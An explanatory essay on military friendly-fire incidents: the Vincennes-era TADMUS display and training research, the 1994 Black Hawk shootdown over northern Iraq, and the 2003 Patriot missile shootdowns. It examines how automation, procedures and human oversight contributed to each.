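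When the evidence conflicts or has gaps, people may build a story that explains it. This idea came from research on jurors, who arrange testimony into a narrative and then choose the verdict that fits it.

A team led by George Kaempf studied how command-level officers in Aegis combat information centers made decisions in 14 real incidents. According to a summary by Hutchins and colleagues, the incidents contained 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do. Analysts judged that officers had reached about 87 per cent of their assessments by matching features and the other 13 per cent by building a story. Only 20 of the 80 decisions about what to do were meant to end the incident, while 24 were meant to improve the ship's tactical position, 22 to manage resources and 14 to get more information. Officers compared several options in only 5 per cent of the 80, or about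 four.

The percentages depend on how the analysts classified each decision, and they come from only 14 incidents. They measure how often officers relied on recognition, not how often recognition was right. On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator wrongly recognised the aircraft as an F-14 making an attack, a pattern familiar from his briefings. A display that only made recognition faster might have helped him reach the wrong answer sooner, so the designers also needed a way to show an officer information that did not fit the pattern he had recognised.

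### Errors in the simulator

Before building anything, Hutchins and colleagues watched six pairs of active-duty officers use the existing displays. In each pair, one officer played the captain and the other played the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons with the captain. Four other Navy personnel played the supporting watch-standers. After about an hour and a half of orientation and training, each pair went through four scenarios of roughly 25 minutes. Each scenario had 11 to 14 contacts of interest and many more in the background.

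The officers made errors much like those made on the Vincennes in 1988. Morrison and colleagues reported that the officers forgot track numbers or mixed them up, recalling 7003 as 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending and approaching aircraft as moving away. Some attached an earlier event to the wrong track, and some kept their first judgement of a contact whatever they learned later.

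These results bear on Johnston's substitution test because other qualified officers, using similar displays and in no danger, also confused climbs with descents. That makes it harder to attribute the false altitude reports to one petty officer's temperament. The results don't show that most crews would have fired on Flight 655, because the scenarios were different and deliberately overloaded, and Morrison and colleagues listed the errors without saying how often each occurred.

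### A track's history and the case against it

With the conventional readout, officers had to keep track of climbs and descents in their heads, and Hutchins and colleagues noted that they might be cycling through three or four contacts a minute. The TADMUS prototype added a panel called the track profile, which plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship, as if seen from the side. The panel drew the aircraft's past path behind its current position and replayed that path each time an officer selected the track. It also outlined the ranges at which the ship's weapons could reach the aircraft and the aircraft's weapons could reach the ship.

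For Flight 655 the panel would have shown a line climbing steadily towards the ship, from 6,160 feet at 34 miles to 9,200 feet at 22 miles and 11,230 feet at 16 miles. When the coordinator began calling out a descent, Rogers's adviser could have seen at a glance that the aircraft had never descended. The panel would also have made it harder to confuse altitude with range, since altitude ran up the screen and range ran across it. Anyone who entered the reused track number 4474 would have seen an aircraft more than 100 miles away.

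A second panel, called the basis for assessment, addressed the belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explained that people tend to form a few hypotheses from early data and struggle to consider others, even when new facts contradict the first ones. For each possible identity, such as threat or non-threat, the panel listed the supporting evidence, the counter-evidence and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. To call a track a threat, for instance, an officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon, and could then send a friendly aircraft to check.

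On 3 July 1988, the case for a threat would have included the departure from a military airfield, the course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings. The case against would have included the civil transponder code, the climb and the lack of radar emissions. One assumption would have been that the pilot could hear the warnings and knew they were meant for him. Nearly all of this information was available on the Vincennes, but it was spread across different places and people.

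The panel could work only with the data it received. If an operator had entered a false Mode II reply against the track, the panel would have shown it as evidence that the aircraft was a fighter. The prototype also labeled each track a threat or non-threat, and an officer in a hurry might accept the label without reading the list. The designers tried to limit this by mostly using status displays, which show the state of things, rather than command displays, which tell people what to do. Officers who tried early versions had asked to see the raw data before deciding to engage.

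### Testing the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the display with eight expert teams, again focusing on the captain and the tactical action officer. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios in a simulator, all crowded with contacts whose identity and intent were unclear. Teams had the prototype beside the usual displays in two scenarios and the usual displays alone in the other two, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order and gave the teams practice with both setups.

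At set points the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but results with and without it were similar towards the end. Expert raters also checked whether the teams had acted as the rules of engagement required. With the prototype, teams were more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat, but they did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar more often than without it.

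The officers also talked less, spending less time passing sensor data to one another and asking fewer questions about speed and altitude, the kind of information that had been misreported over the Vincennes's voice circuits. They rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

The experiment is decent evidence that the display helped officers notice threats sooner, but weaker evidence that it would have saved an airliner. The published measures do not include how many harmless aircraft the teams attacked. Officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding such attacks, but this was only their opinion. The researchers also could not test the panels separately, so the effect of the altitude history alone is unknown.

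Their explanation of the warnings result is unconvincing. They had expected better-informed teams to take provocative steps later, but they found no difference and suggested that confident officers might reasonably hold back. That explanation would fit either result, so it doesn't support the display. The statistics are also weaker than they look. The test of spoken sensor data appears to treat eight teams as 16 independent pairs of observations, though two results from the same team are likely to be similar.

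### Training, and what left the laboratory

The other half of TADMUS was meant to improve how a watch team worked together. In June 1999, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described a course that had been shortened because the full TADMUS training would have taken about twelve and a half hours. Students first spent two and a half hours on computer lessons in decision making. A half-hour workshop then taught them to recognise good teamwork, including how members pass on information and support one another. Two practice scenarios followed, each with a briefing before and a debriefing after. In the second debriefing, the student captain led the team in finding its own mistakes.

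In debriefings, an instructor could pause the prototype's recording at a difficult moment. For example, the rules of engagement required crews to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In a narrow sea, the aircraft might by then be close enough to fire on the ship. Inexperienced students often mishandled this situation, and the replay let them plan what they would do next time.

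The researchers identified learning objectives for decision making, teamwork and stress management, and gave priority to the first two. Fogarty had blamed stress for much of what went wrong, but the final experiment, eleven years later, taught officers mainly to check and share information. Crowe had asked for something similar in 1988, when he wrote that senior watch-standers should confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just as a captain was about to fire.

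The experiment was to compare eight six-member teams that had the training and the prototype display with eight that had neither. All the participants were experienced officers studying at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School. This design could show whether the training and display worked in combination, but it could not cleanly separate their effects, although five teams had tried the display alone in 1998.

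The prototype was still some way from use on warships in the late 1990s, and no ship is known to have carried it by 2000. In 1998 Schmorrow was still studying its usability in a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*. A year later Johnston and colleagues were running it in step with the simulator, but the two programs did not communicate, so role-players had to cover for any discrepancies.

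Training came closer to fleet use than changes to the displays did. Researchers had refined the teamwork method in a separate programme for shipboard instructors, and McCarthy, Johnston and Paris described a self-paced TADMUS trainer at a time when smaller budgets and crews were pushing the Navy to train more people at sea. How many ships used either is unclear. Training was probably easier to adopt because an instructor could teach a crew to question an altitude report without altering the consoles, while the Navy would have had to change the combat system to show the crew the altitude history.

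## The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of the Vincennes had a few minutes to decide, during a gun battle, whether to fire on an aircraft that seemed to be attacking. The F-15 pilots faced none of these pressures. The helicopters were flying away from the area the fighters were there to protect, and controllers on an American radar aircraft were in radio contact with both the fighters and the helicopters.

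All the aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, an international mission to protect Iraq's Kurds. Since 1991 it had barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. Fighters based in Turkey patrolled this no-fly zone, and the Black Hawks carried supplies and officials to Kurdish towns. An Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft, which carries a large radar and a team of controllers, directed air traffic from over Turkey. An officer on board, known as the Airborne Command Element, acted for headquarters and could order fighters to break off.

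Major General James Andrus led the Air Force accident board, which took testimony from 137 witnesses and reported in six weeks. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), later reviewed the board's work in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

### Codes, radios and a missing symbol

The Black Hawks flew into the zone about an hour before the F-15s and landed at Zakhu, a town just inside it. Written orders required fighters to search the zone before anyone else entered. The helicopter crews had an exemption for their frequent trips to Zakhu, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The daily flight schedule gave times for other aircraft but listed the helicopters only "as required."

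Pilots entering the zone had to switch radio frequencies and change their code for Mode I, a general IFF signal, from 42 to 52. The Black Hawk crews did neither. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely kept code 42 inside the zone and that no one had corrected them.

The F-15 and Black Hawk pilots needed more than a shared frequency to talk to each other. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) explained that the F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not. The F-15 pilots' orders listed the aircraft types for which they should switch off the anti-jamming mode, but the list omitted Black Hawks.

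When they left Zakhu, the helicopter crews radioed the AWACS that they were heading for "Lima", the code word for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone. The controller who took the call did not know the code word or look it up, and he assumed the helicopters would stay near the border.

A letter H marked the helicopters' track on the controllers' screens. When the Black Hawks flew among the mountains, their radar and IFF returns faded. The computer kept moving the track at its last known speed and heading, but at one point the H became detached from it. The surveillance officer sent an attention arrow to the screen of Captain Jim Wang, the senior director, who supervised the controllers. Wang did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds. The H also disappeared.

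Wang later said that the crew assumed the helicopters had landed. Commanders on the ground saw the same picture by data link, and he did not want to send them a position that nobody could confirm. But removing the symbol made airspace that contained friendly helicopters look empty.

### The interception

Captain Eric Wickson led the two F-15s. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, was also his squadron commander. Two minutes after they entered the zone, Wickson's radar picked up a low, slow-moving contact. He queried it in Mode I and saw no friendly reply. He reported the contact, and the AWACS crew answered that they had nothing on radar there. Wickson then queried it in Mode IV, the encrypted signal, and got a friendly reply for about a second and then none. He reported the contact again, and this time a controller confirmed radar returns at that spot but did not mention the Black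 Hawks.

By then the AWACS had begun to receive the helicopters' IFF replies again. The replies were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shootdown, then continuous for two minutes, until the returns from the fighters and the helicopters were too close together to separate on the screen. Andrus found no evidence that anyone aboard the AWACS had noticed the replies.

Each pilot made one pass to look at the helicopters. Wickson told GAO that he saw them for three or four seconds, and May, who was farther away, for two or three. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on their sides, where the Soviet-designed Hinds that Iraq flew carry weapons. The pilots had little training in recognising Army helicopters, and their photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the tanks.

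Wickson checked a book of silhouettes, decided that he had seen Hinds and asked May to confirm. May replied "tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. Wickson told the AWACS that he was engaging and fired one missile at the rear helicopter. May shot down the other on Wickson's instruction.

### What the accident board left out

Andrus attributed the shootdown to "a chain of events" that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the pilots' misidentification. He also wrote, in an opinion that GAO reprinted, that Wickson had acted within the rules of engagement.

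Andrus thought that Wickson saw no Mode I reply because the helicopters were sending the wrong code. GAO rejected this, citing a later Air Force analysis. With the settings Wickson described for some of his queries, the F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code. The correction matters because Andrus had put part of the fault on the Army crews killed in the shootdown.

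The analysis could not explain the silence, and no one has explained the Mode IV failure either. Andrus suggested several possible causes, including mountains blocking the signal and garbled replies from two helicopters flying close together. Tests found nothing wrong with the equipment in Wickson's aircraft. Wickson reported a positive Mode IV reply on the day of the shootdown, but nine days later he described it as a momentary anomaly.

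The board also failed to mention a rule that, if followed, might have saved the helicopters. The operation's Airspace Control Order required pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. Wickson and May had read the order, but they reported only to the controllers. The board's legal adviser told GAO that the board had not thought this significant because the Airborne Command Element officer was already listening. That officer testified that he did not step in because he had no idea the pilots would fire so quickly.

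About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element officer's order to stop pursuing an Iraqi aircraft. At a meeting afterward, the director of operations told the F-15 representative that this officer's decisions were final. GAO could not establish whether May, who commanded the F-15 detachment, attended the meeting.

Officials of the operation said there was no need to hurry, because the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and returned before the helicopters could have left the zone. The task force's commander, Brigadier General Jeffrey Pilkington, suspected that the F-15 pilots were motivated by rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. Pilkington was giving an opinion about motive while under investigation himself, so his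 view carries less weight than the written order. May said, "We should have taken another pass."

### Practical drift

In *Friendly Fire* (2002), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, asked how so many trained people could each do something that seemed normal and together destroy two friendly helicopters. His answer was practical drift, in which units gradually adapt written procedures to their own work until one unit's practice no longer matches what another expects.

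In Snook's account, the process has four stages. In the first, planners write rules for units that all depend closely on one another. In Provide Comfort, all aircraft were to wait for the fighters' search, change their codes and frequencies at the border, and come under the controller responsible for the zone.

Once operations began, the units depended very little on one another. Black Hawks usually flew just across the border to Zakhu, far below the F-15s, so following the rules took effort and brought no visible benefit.

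People then do what works for their own jobs. The helicopter crews kept using the code and radio frequency for flights outside the zone after they had entered it. The en route controller kept handling them there, since transferring them to another controller for a short trip was a nuisance. An F-16 squadron that sometimes flew low obtained the helicopters' schedules itself, while the F-15 squadron had no such need. These habits caused no trouble for more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours, so no one had reason to revisit them.

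In the last stage, the units suddenly depend on one another again. On 14 April the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone while the F-15s were searching it. Each group followed its own habits but expected the others to follow the common rules. Wickson and May assumed there were no friendly aircraft in the zone because the fighters always went first.

Practical drift explains the codes and the missing handover well, because witnesses described both as routine before the accident. It explains the decision to fire less well. Reporting to the Airborne Command Element may also have fallen out of use, as the board's legal adviser suggested, but the director of operations had restated that officer's authority only days before, and practical drift, which is unknowing, does not describe a unit that disregards a recent reminder.

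### Who was meant to prevent it

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control, in which an organisation has to impose limits, called safety constraints, on what the people and machines below it do. In her method, the analyst lists who was responsible for each constraint, then asks which instructions were missing and what those people wrongly believed about the situation they were controlling. The table gives Leveson and her colleagues' main findings on the shootdown.

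| Level | What it was meant to ensure | What people there wrongly believed |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | Identify every aircraft before firing and follow the rules of engagement | No friendly helicopters were in the zone |
| Black Hawk pilots | Use the zone's code and frequency | The same settings served inside and outside the zone |
| AWACS controllers | Track all aircraft and warn the fighters about friendly ones | The helicopters had landed or were near the border, and tracking them was another person's job |
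| Airborne Command Element | Control combat and enforce the rules of engagement | The pilots would ask him before firing |
| Task force commander and staffs | Give all units consistent procedures and schedules, and check what they did | The units were coordinating, and every squadron had the helicopters' schedules |

Pilkington's mistaken belief came from his own experience. He flew F-16s with the squadron that had obtained the helicopter schedules, and he assumed everyone received them. When he rode on the Black Hawks as a passenger, he got the impression that the AWACS was following them closely. No formal check existed that could have corrected him.

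The controllers had been poorly prepared, and this was the crew's first day working together. They had done only one of the two required simulator sessions, and it used outdated maps and rules and included no Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. Two experienced instructors were on board to help with local practice, but one was on a break in the galley and the other had gone to the rest area, where he read and took a nap.

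### Where the two accounts differ

Both analyses include local adaptation. They disagree first about why the Black Hawks were not handed over to the controller responsible for the zone. Snook attributed this to a broken computer terminal that kept the two controllers from sitting side by side. Leveson and colleagues replied that controllers did not normally hand helicopters over even when they sat together. Their reply is more convincing on this point, and it fits the idea of practical drift better than Snook's own explanation does.

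The larger disagreement is about where the gaps came from. In the drift account, people abandon workable rules, but Leveson and colleagues found that in some cases there was no rule to abandon because no one had written procedures for controlling helicopters in the zone. Other gaps arose because one part of the organisation changed while another stayed the same. The Air Force had new radios but the Army did not. After the mission changed in September 1991, the task force abolished the post that linked the helicopter unit with the air staff and never updated the operations plan.

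Snook thought the pilots acted quickly because of defensive reactions that fighter pilots practise until they are automatic, and because of a rare chance of combat in peacetime. Leveson and her co-authors thought other explanations were possible and doubted that anyone could settle the matter, since the pilots were facing prosecution when they gave their later accounts.

The choice of theory affects the remedy. If drift is the main cause, rewriting the rules may only restart the process, because people will adapt the new rules too. Leveson expects people to adapt rules and holds that senior officers must keep checking that the adaptations remain safe. One accident is not enough evidence to choose between the two theories. Leveson's has the practical advantage of identifying who should have been checking, though missing controls, like latent conditions, are easy to find after an accident.

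### One court-martial, no conviction

On the day of the shootdown, the Secretary of Defense replaced a confidential safety inquiry with Andrus's public one. The military then investigated 14 officers for possible offences, and two Air Force commands handled the cases.

One command charged five officers who had been on the AWACS with dereliction of duty. Its inquiry officer decided against negligent homicide charges, reasoning that the pilots' misidentification was an independent act the controllers could not have foreseen. After a hearing with 48 witnesses, only Wang was court-martialed. He argued that nothing on his screen had identified the helicopters as friendly, and the court acquitted him.

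The other command gave the inquiry into the pilots to the head of their own wing, who relied on the board's evidence and interviewed no one. He charged May with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but did not charge Wickson, who had made the identification and fired first. At May's hearing, Wickson testified under immunity as the prosecution's only witness. The military judge concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May said "tally two", which relieved May of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The command dropped the charges against May and dismissed dereliction charges against two senior officers.

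Of the 14 officers, one was acquitted, one received a reprimand as non-judicial punishment, nine received administrative letters and three faced no action. Pilkington also lost his command. In 1995, as Congress was taking up the case, the Air Force Chief of Staff reviewed the files and found that several officers' performance evaluations did not mention their failures. He wrote critical letters for seven officers, including Pilkington. He barred Wickson, who had led the attack, and May from flying for three years. He also barred Wang, despite his acquittal, and two other controllers from controlling aircraft for at least as long, so those who had failed to warn Wickson received much the same penalty as he did.

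Within a day or so of the shootdown, commanders had begun to put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, install radios that could reach the fighters, paint white stripes on the rotor blades and restrict attacks on Iraqi helicopters. An Air Force task force concluded that two failures of individual performance had contributed to the shootdown and that there was no wider problem. It nevertheless recommended retraining every AWACS crew, and the number of crews rose from 28 to 40 by August 1996. These changes fixed the particular mismatches of 14 April, but American crews had problems with missing or misleading IFF signals again in 2003 and 2024.

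### Whether anyone was responsible

The publisher's description of Snook's *Friendly Fire* states that after almost two years of investigation "no culprit emerged". Some relatives of the dead found this hard to accept, and the mother of one victim wrote a book accusing the government of a cover-up. One Air Force official estimated that 130 mistakes caused the accident, and if so, each person involved can blame the other mistakes. Something like this happened in the prosecutions, where the pilots' error protected the controllers from homicide charges and Wickson's haste protected May.

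Leveson wanted accident models to "go beyond assigning blame", but people can still be held responsible under her method. An analyst using it first asks who had the duty to enforce each constraint, and so considers people whom a trial of Wang alone would have left out. Pilkington had a duty to find out whether his units were coordinating. He had also asked several times for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, and the general who told him none could be spared bears some responsibility for the weak supervision that followed.

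The objection applies more strongly to the way the board used the idea. According to its legal adviser, the board focused on command failures partly because it thought the whole operation had deteriorated, and this was one reason it did not discuss the pilots' duty to report. The officer who decided the pilots' charges then worked from the board's evidence. GAO thought a fuller report might have raised questions useful in the disciplinary cases, but found it hard to predict whether a call to the Airborne Command Element would have saved the helicopters.

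Johnston's substitution test can separate some of these failures. Another Black Hawk crew would probably have kept the wrong code, since others did, and another controller would probably have kept the helicopters on the wrong frequency. Another qualified pilot would have been much less likely to fire at a slow, harmless aircraft after looking at it for a few seconds, without waiting for a clear answer from his wingman or asking the officer whose job was to decide. The trouble the week before shows that other F-15 pilots besides Wickson and May were impatient with that officer. Their commanders therefore share responsibility, but this doesn't excuse the decision to fire.

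## Patriot missile crews and automated identification, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in the spring of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Unlike the F-15 pilots who fired on the Black Hawks in 1994, the Patriot crews never saw their targets. They worked from symbols on a screen, and the computer had classified each aircraft as an incoming enemy missile.

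### What the computer decides

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, launchers and a control van with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer opens a track and classifies it as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket of the kind Iraq fired) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The computer bases this on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, and the lack of an IFF reply counts towards a hostile class. The crew sees a symbol for the class.

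In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. A distracted operator therefore prevents a launch in the first mode but allows one in the second. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. The two modes fit neighbouring steps on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, reprinted in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). At one step the computer acts if the operator approves, and at the next the operator has a limited time to veto.

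John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse. Its designers still adapted Safeguard's logic, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

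When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Scud engagements were too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley heard of near misses involving friendly aircraft in that war, but there was no accident, and the Army left the war confident in the system.

In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The computer's classification therefore largely determined whether a crew was allowed to fire. A crew with no mission to fire at an aircraft could fire at it if the computer displayed it as a missile.

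### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London). The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) named the crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

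The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They launched, and their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet, just after Main had begun his descent.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

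The battery's equipment for querying aircraft in the encrypted Mode IV was working, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during its mission. Ground crew had checked the aircraft's IFF set before engine start. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. Pilots had procedures for returning with a broken IFF set, but Main and Williams could use them only if they knew it was broken. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode I, the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

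This battery was unusually isolated because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link of their own. The board thought this might explain the missing Mode I codes, and that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

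Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and when the crew could launch. The difference matters for judging the crew because only the longer figure leaves time to radio the neighbouring battery.

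The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited would have risked being hit. Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). The board criticised the rules as not robust enough to prevent a crew from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft.

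### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

Aircrew had also become wary of Patriot. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that on 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. The Defense Science Board counted this as a third friendly-fire incident, in which the aircrew mistook the battery for an enemy one.

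On 2 April the system displayed a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer controlling engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare the launchers. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

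The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker as it approaches its target and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile to find, so the seeker locked on to an F/A-18. The missile destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* named as Lieutenant Nathan White. IFF was of little use for checking the track because the track did not come from an aircraft that could answer. Hawley believed the launch crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

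The standby arrangement was a sensible reaction to the Tornado's loss, but it turned an ordinary order to prepare into an order to fire. Hawley thought that the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A crew can lose track of a workaround more easily than a permanent feature, particularly when the workaround has been in use for less than two weeks.

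An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director. It held that he should have aborted the missile because he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias and said the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The board's criticism is fair only if the tactical director's console showed the evidence at the time, and even then another director might not have noticed it in the seconds available. The inquiry reports Hawley drew on were classified, so outsiders cannot check what the console showed.

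The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot fired no more missiles in the campaign, and there were no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. The lack of a third shootdown is therefore not evidence that crews had improved.

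### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley and his colleagues called the 18 per cent rate of friendly engagements unacceptable. The rate accurately describes what happened but is a poor estimate of how often Patriot would err in another war. One fewer friendly shootdown would have made it one in ten, and one more would have made it one in four. If the engagements had been independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, because the F/A-18 was lost under a procedure that commanders had adopted after the Tornado shootdown.

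The rate also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had launched 90 and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have been about 2 per cent of engagements.

The Defense Science Board used a different denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, including allied ones, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a very unlikely failure could cause a few accidents. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, a rate more useful to a pilot worried about Patriot than to a crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol, for whom the 18 per cent is closer to the relevant figure. Neither figure is the computer's error rate, because both omit misclassifications on which no one fired.

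The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Eight of the nine engagements with ballistic missiles were certain successes, the ninth was a probable one, and none of those missiles caused damage or casualties. Any change that slowed crews down would have to preserve this performance.

### From attention to task design

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory to examine the human side of the shootdowns. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) records his complaints of a "lack of vigilance" among operators, who seemed unaware of what their displays showed and had an "absolute trust in automation". In an email, he asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom".

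Over the summer and autumn, Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed experienced people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than have each shootdown reconstructed again. The team therefore built a causal model of the chain of conditions that led to the crews' behaviour, and briefed him in October 2004.

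The model starts with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. For Patriot, Hawley found that designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks were left to the crew, whether people could do them, how to train them, and how reliable the crew and computer would be together. Tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and the Army, though it knew about the problem, did not account for it in training or procedures.

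Success in 1991 encouraged a culture of trusting the system without question. Training relied on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and personnel practices put inexperienced people in key positions. The last step in the model's causal chain is what Vane had noticed, that operators did not check the computer's conclusions. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley traced the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

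The team recommended rethinking automation, operators' roles and command relationships so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and asked the Army to reconsider how much expertise a crew needed. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) wrote that what they called positive human control required a decision to fire to come from conscious problem-solving. An operator who simply accepted the computer's recommendation did not meet this standard.

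The study has the usual weaknesses of a case study. The team knew how both engagements had ended, Vane's question already presumed deep causes, and the study did not compare the crews with others who had the same training but avoided a mistake. Hawley had also been warning the Army about automated air defence for years. The claim that the Army ignored him is his own, but his Army research note, Hawley (1994), *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, shows that his interest in the problem predated the shootdowns. Hindsight is therefore a less likely explanation for his views, though he may have been more inclined to find what he expected.

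### Three reviews compared

The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry reached overlapping conclusions by different routes.

| | Hawley | Defense Science Board | Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Human causes of both shootdowns | Patriot's performance throughout the war | The Tornado alone |
| Main evidence | Inquiry documents, interviews, observation of crews | Briefings from the services, contractors and analysts | Wreckage, flight data, witness statements |
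| Main faults | Poorly planned automation, rote training, uncritical trust | Poor Mode IV performance, weak links between systems, largely automatic operation | Broad missile criteria, weak rules, failed IFF, isolated battery, generic training |
| Main remedies | Soldiers in control of firing; more expert crews | Repair Mode IV, share the air picture, give operators more control | Check IFF after take-off, warn aircrew of every IFF failure, coordinate airspace better |

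All three found fault with training. The British summary calls the Tornado battery's crew "fully trained", while the American board of inquiry thought Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews with such limited training. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the Army's standard for certifying crews was low. People interviewed by Hawley's team compared basic crew certification to a learner's permit.

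This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because Hawley's team relied on the Army's inquiries and the Defense Science Board heard briefings about the same investigations. The British board had its own physical evidence but shared information with the American investigators.

The reviews differ more on remedies. According to the British board, a working Mode IV reply would have saved the Tornado whatever the crew's expertise. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode IV had performed badly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. But better IFF would not have removed the false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18. Hawley's remedies apply to both cases, but they are harder to carry out and their effect is harder to measure.

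### Supervising a system that is usually right

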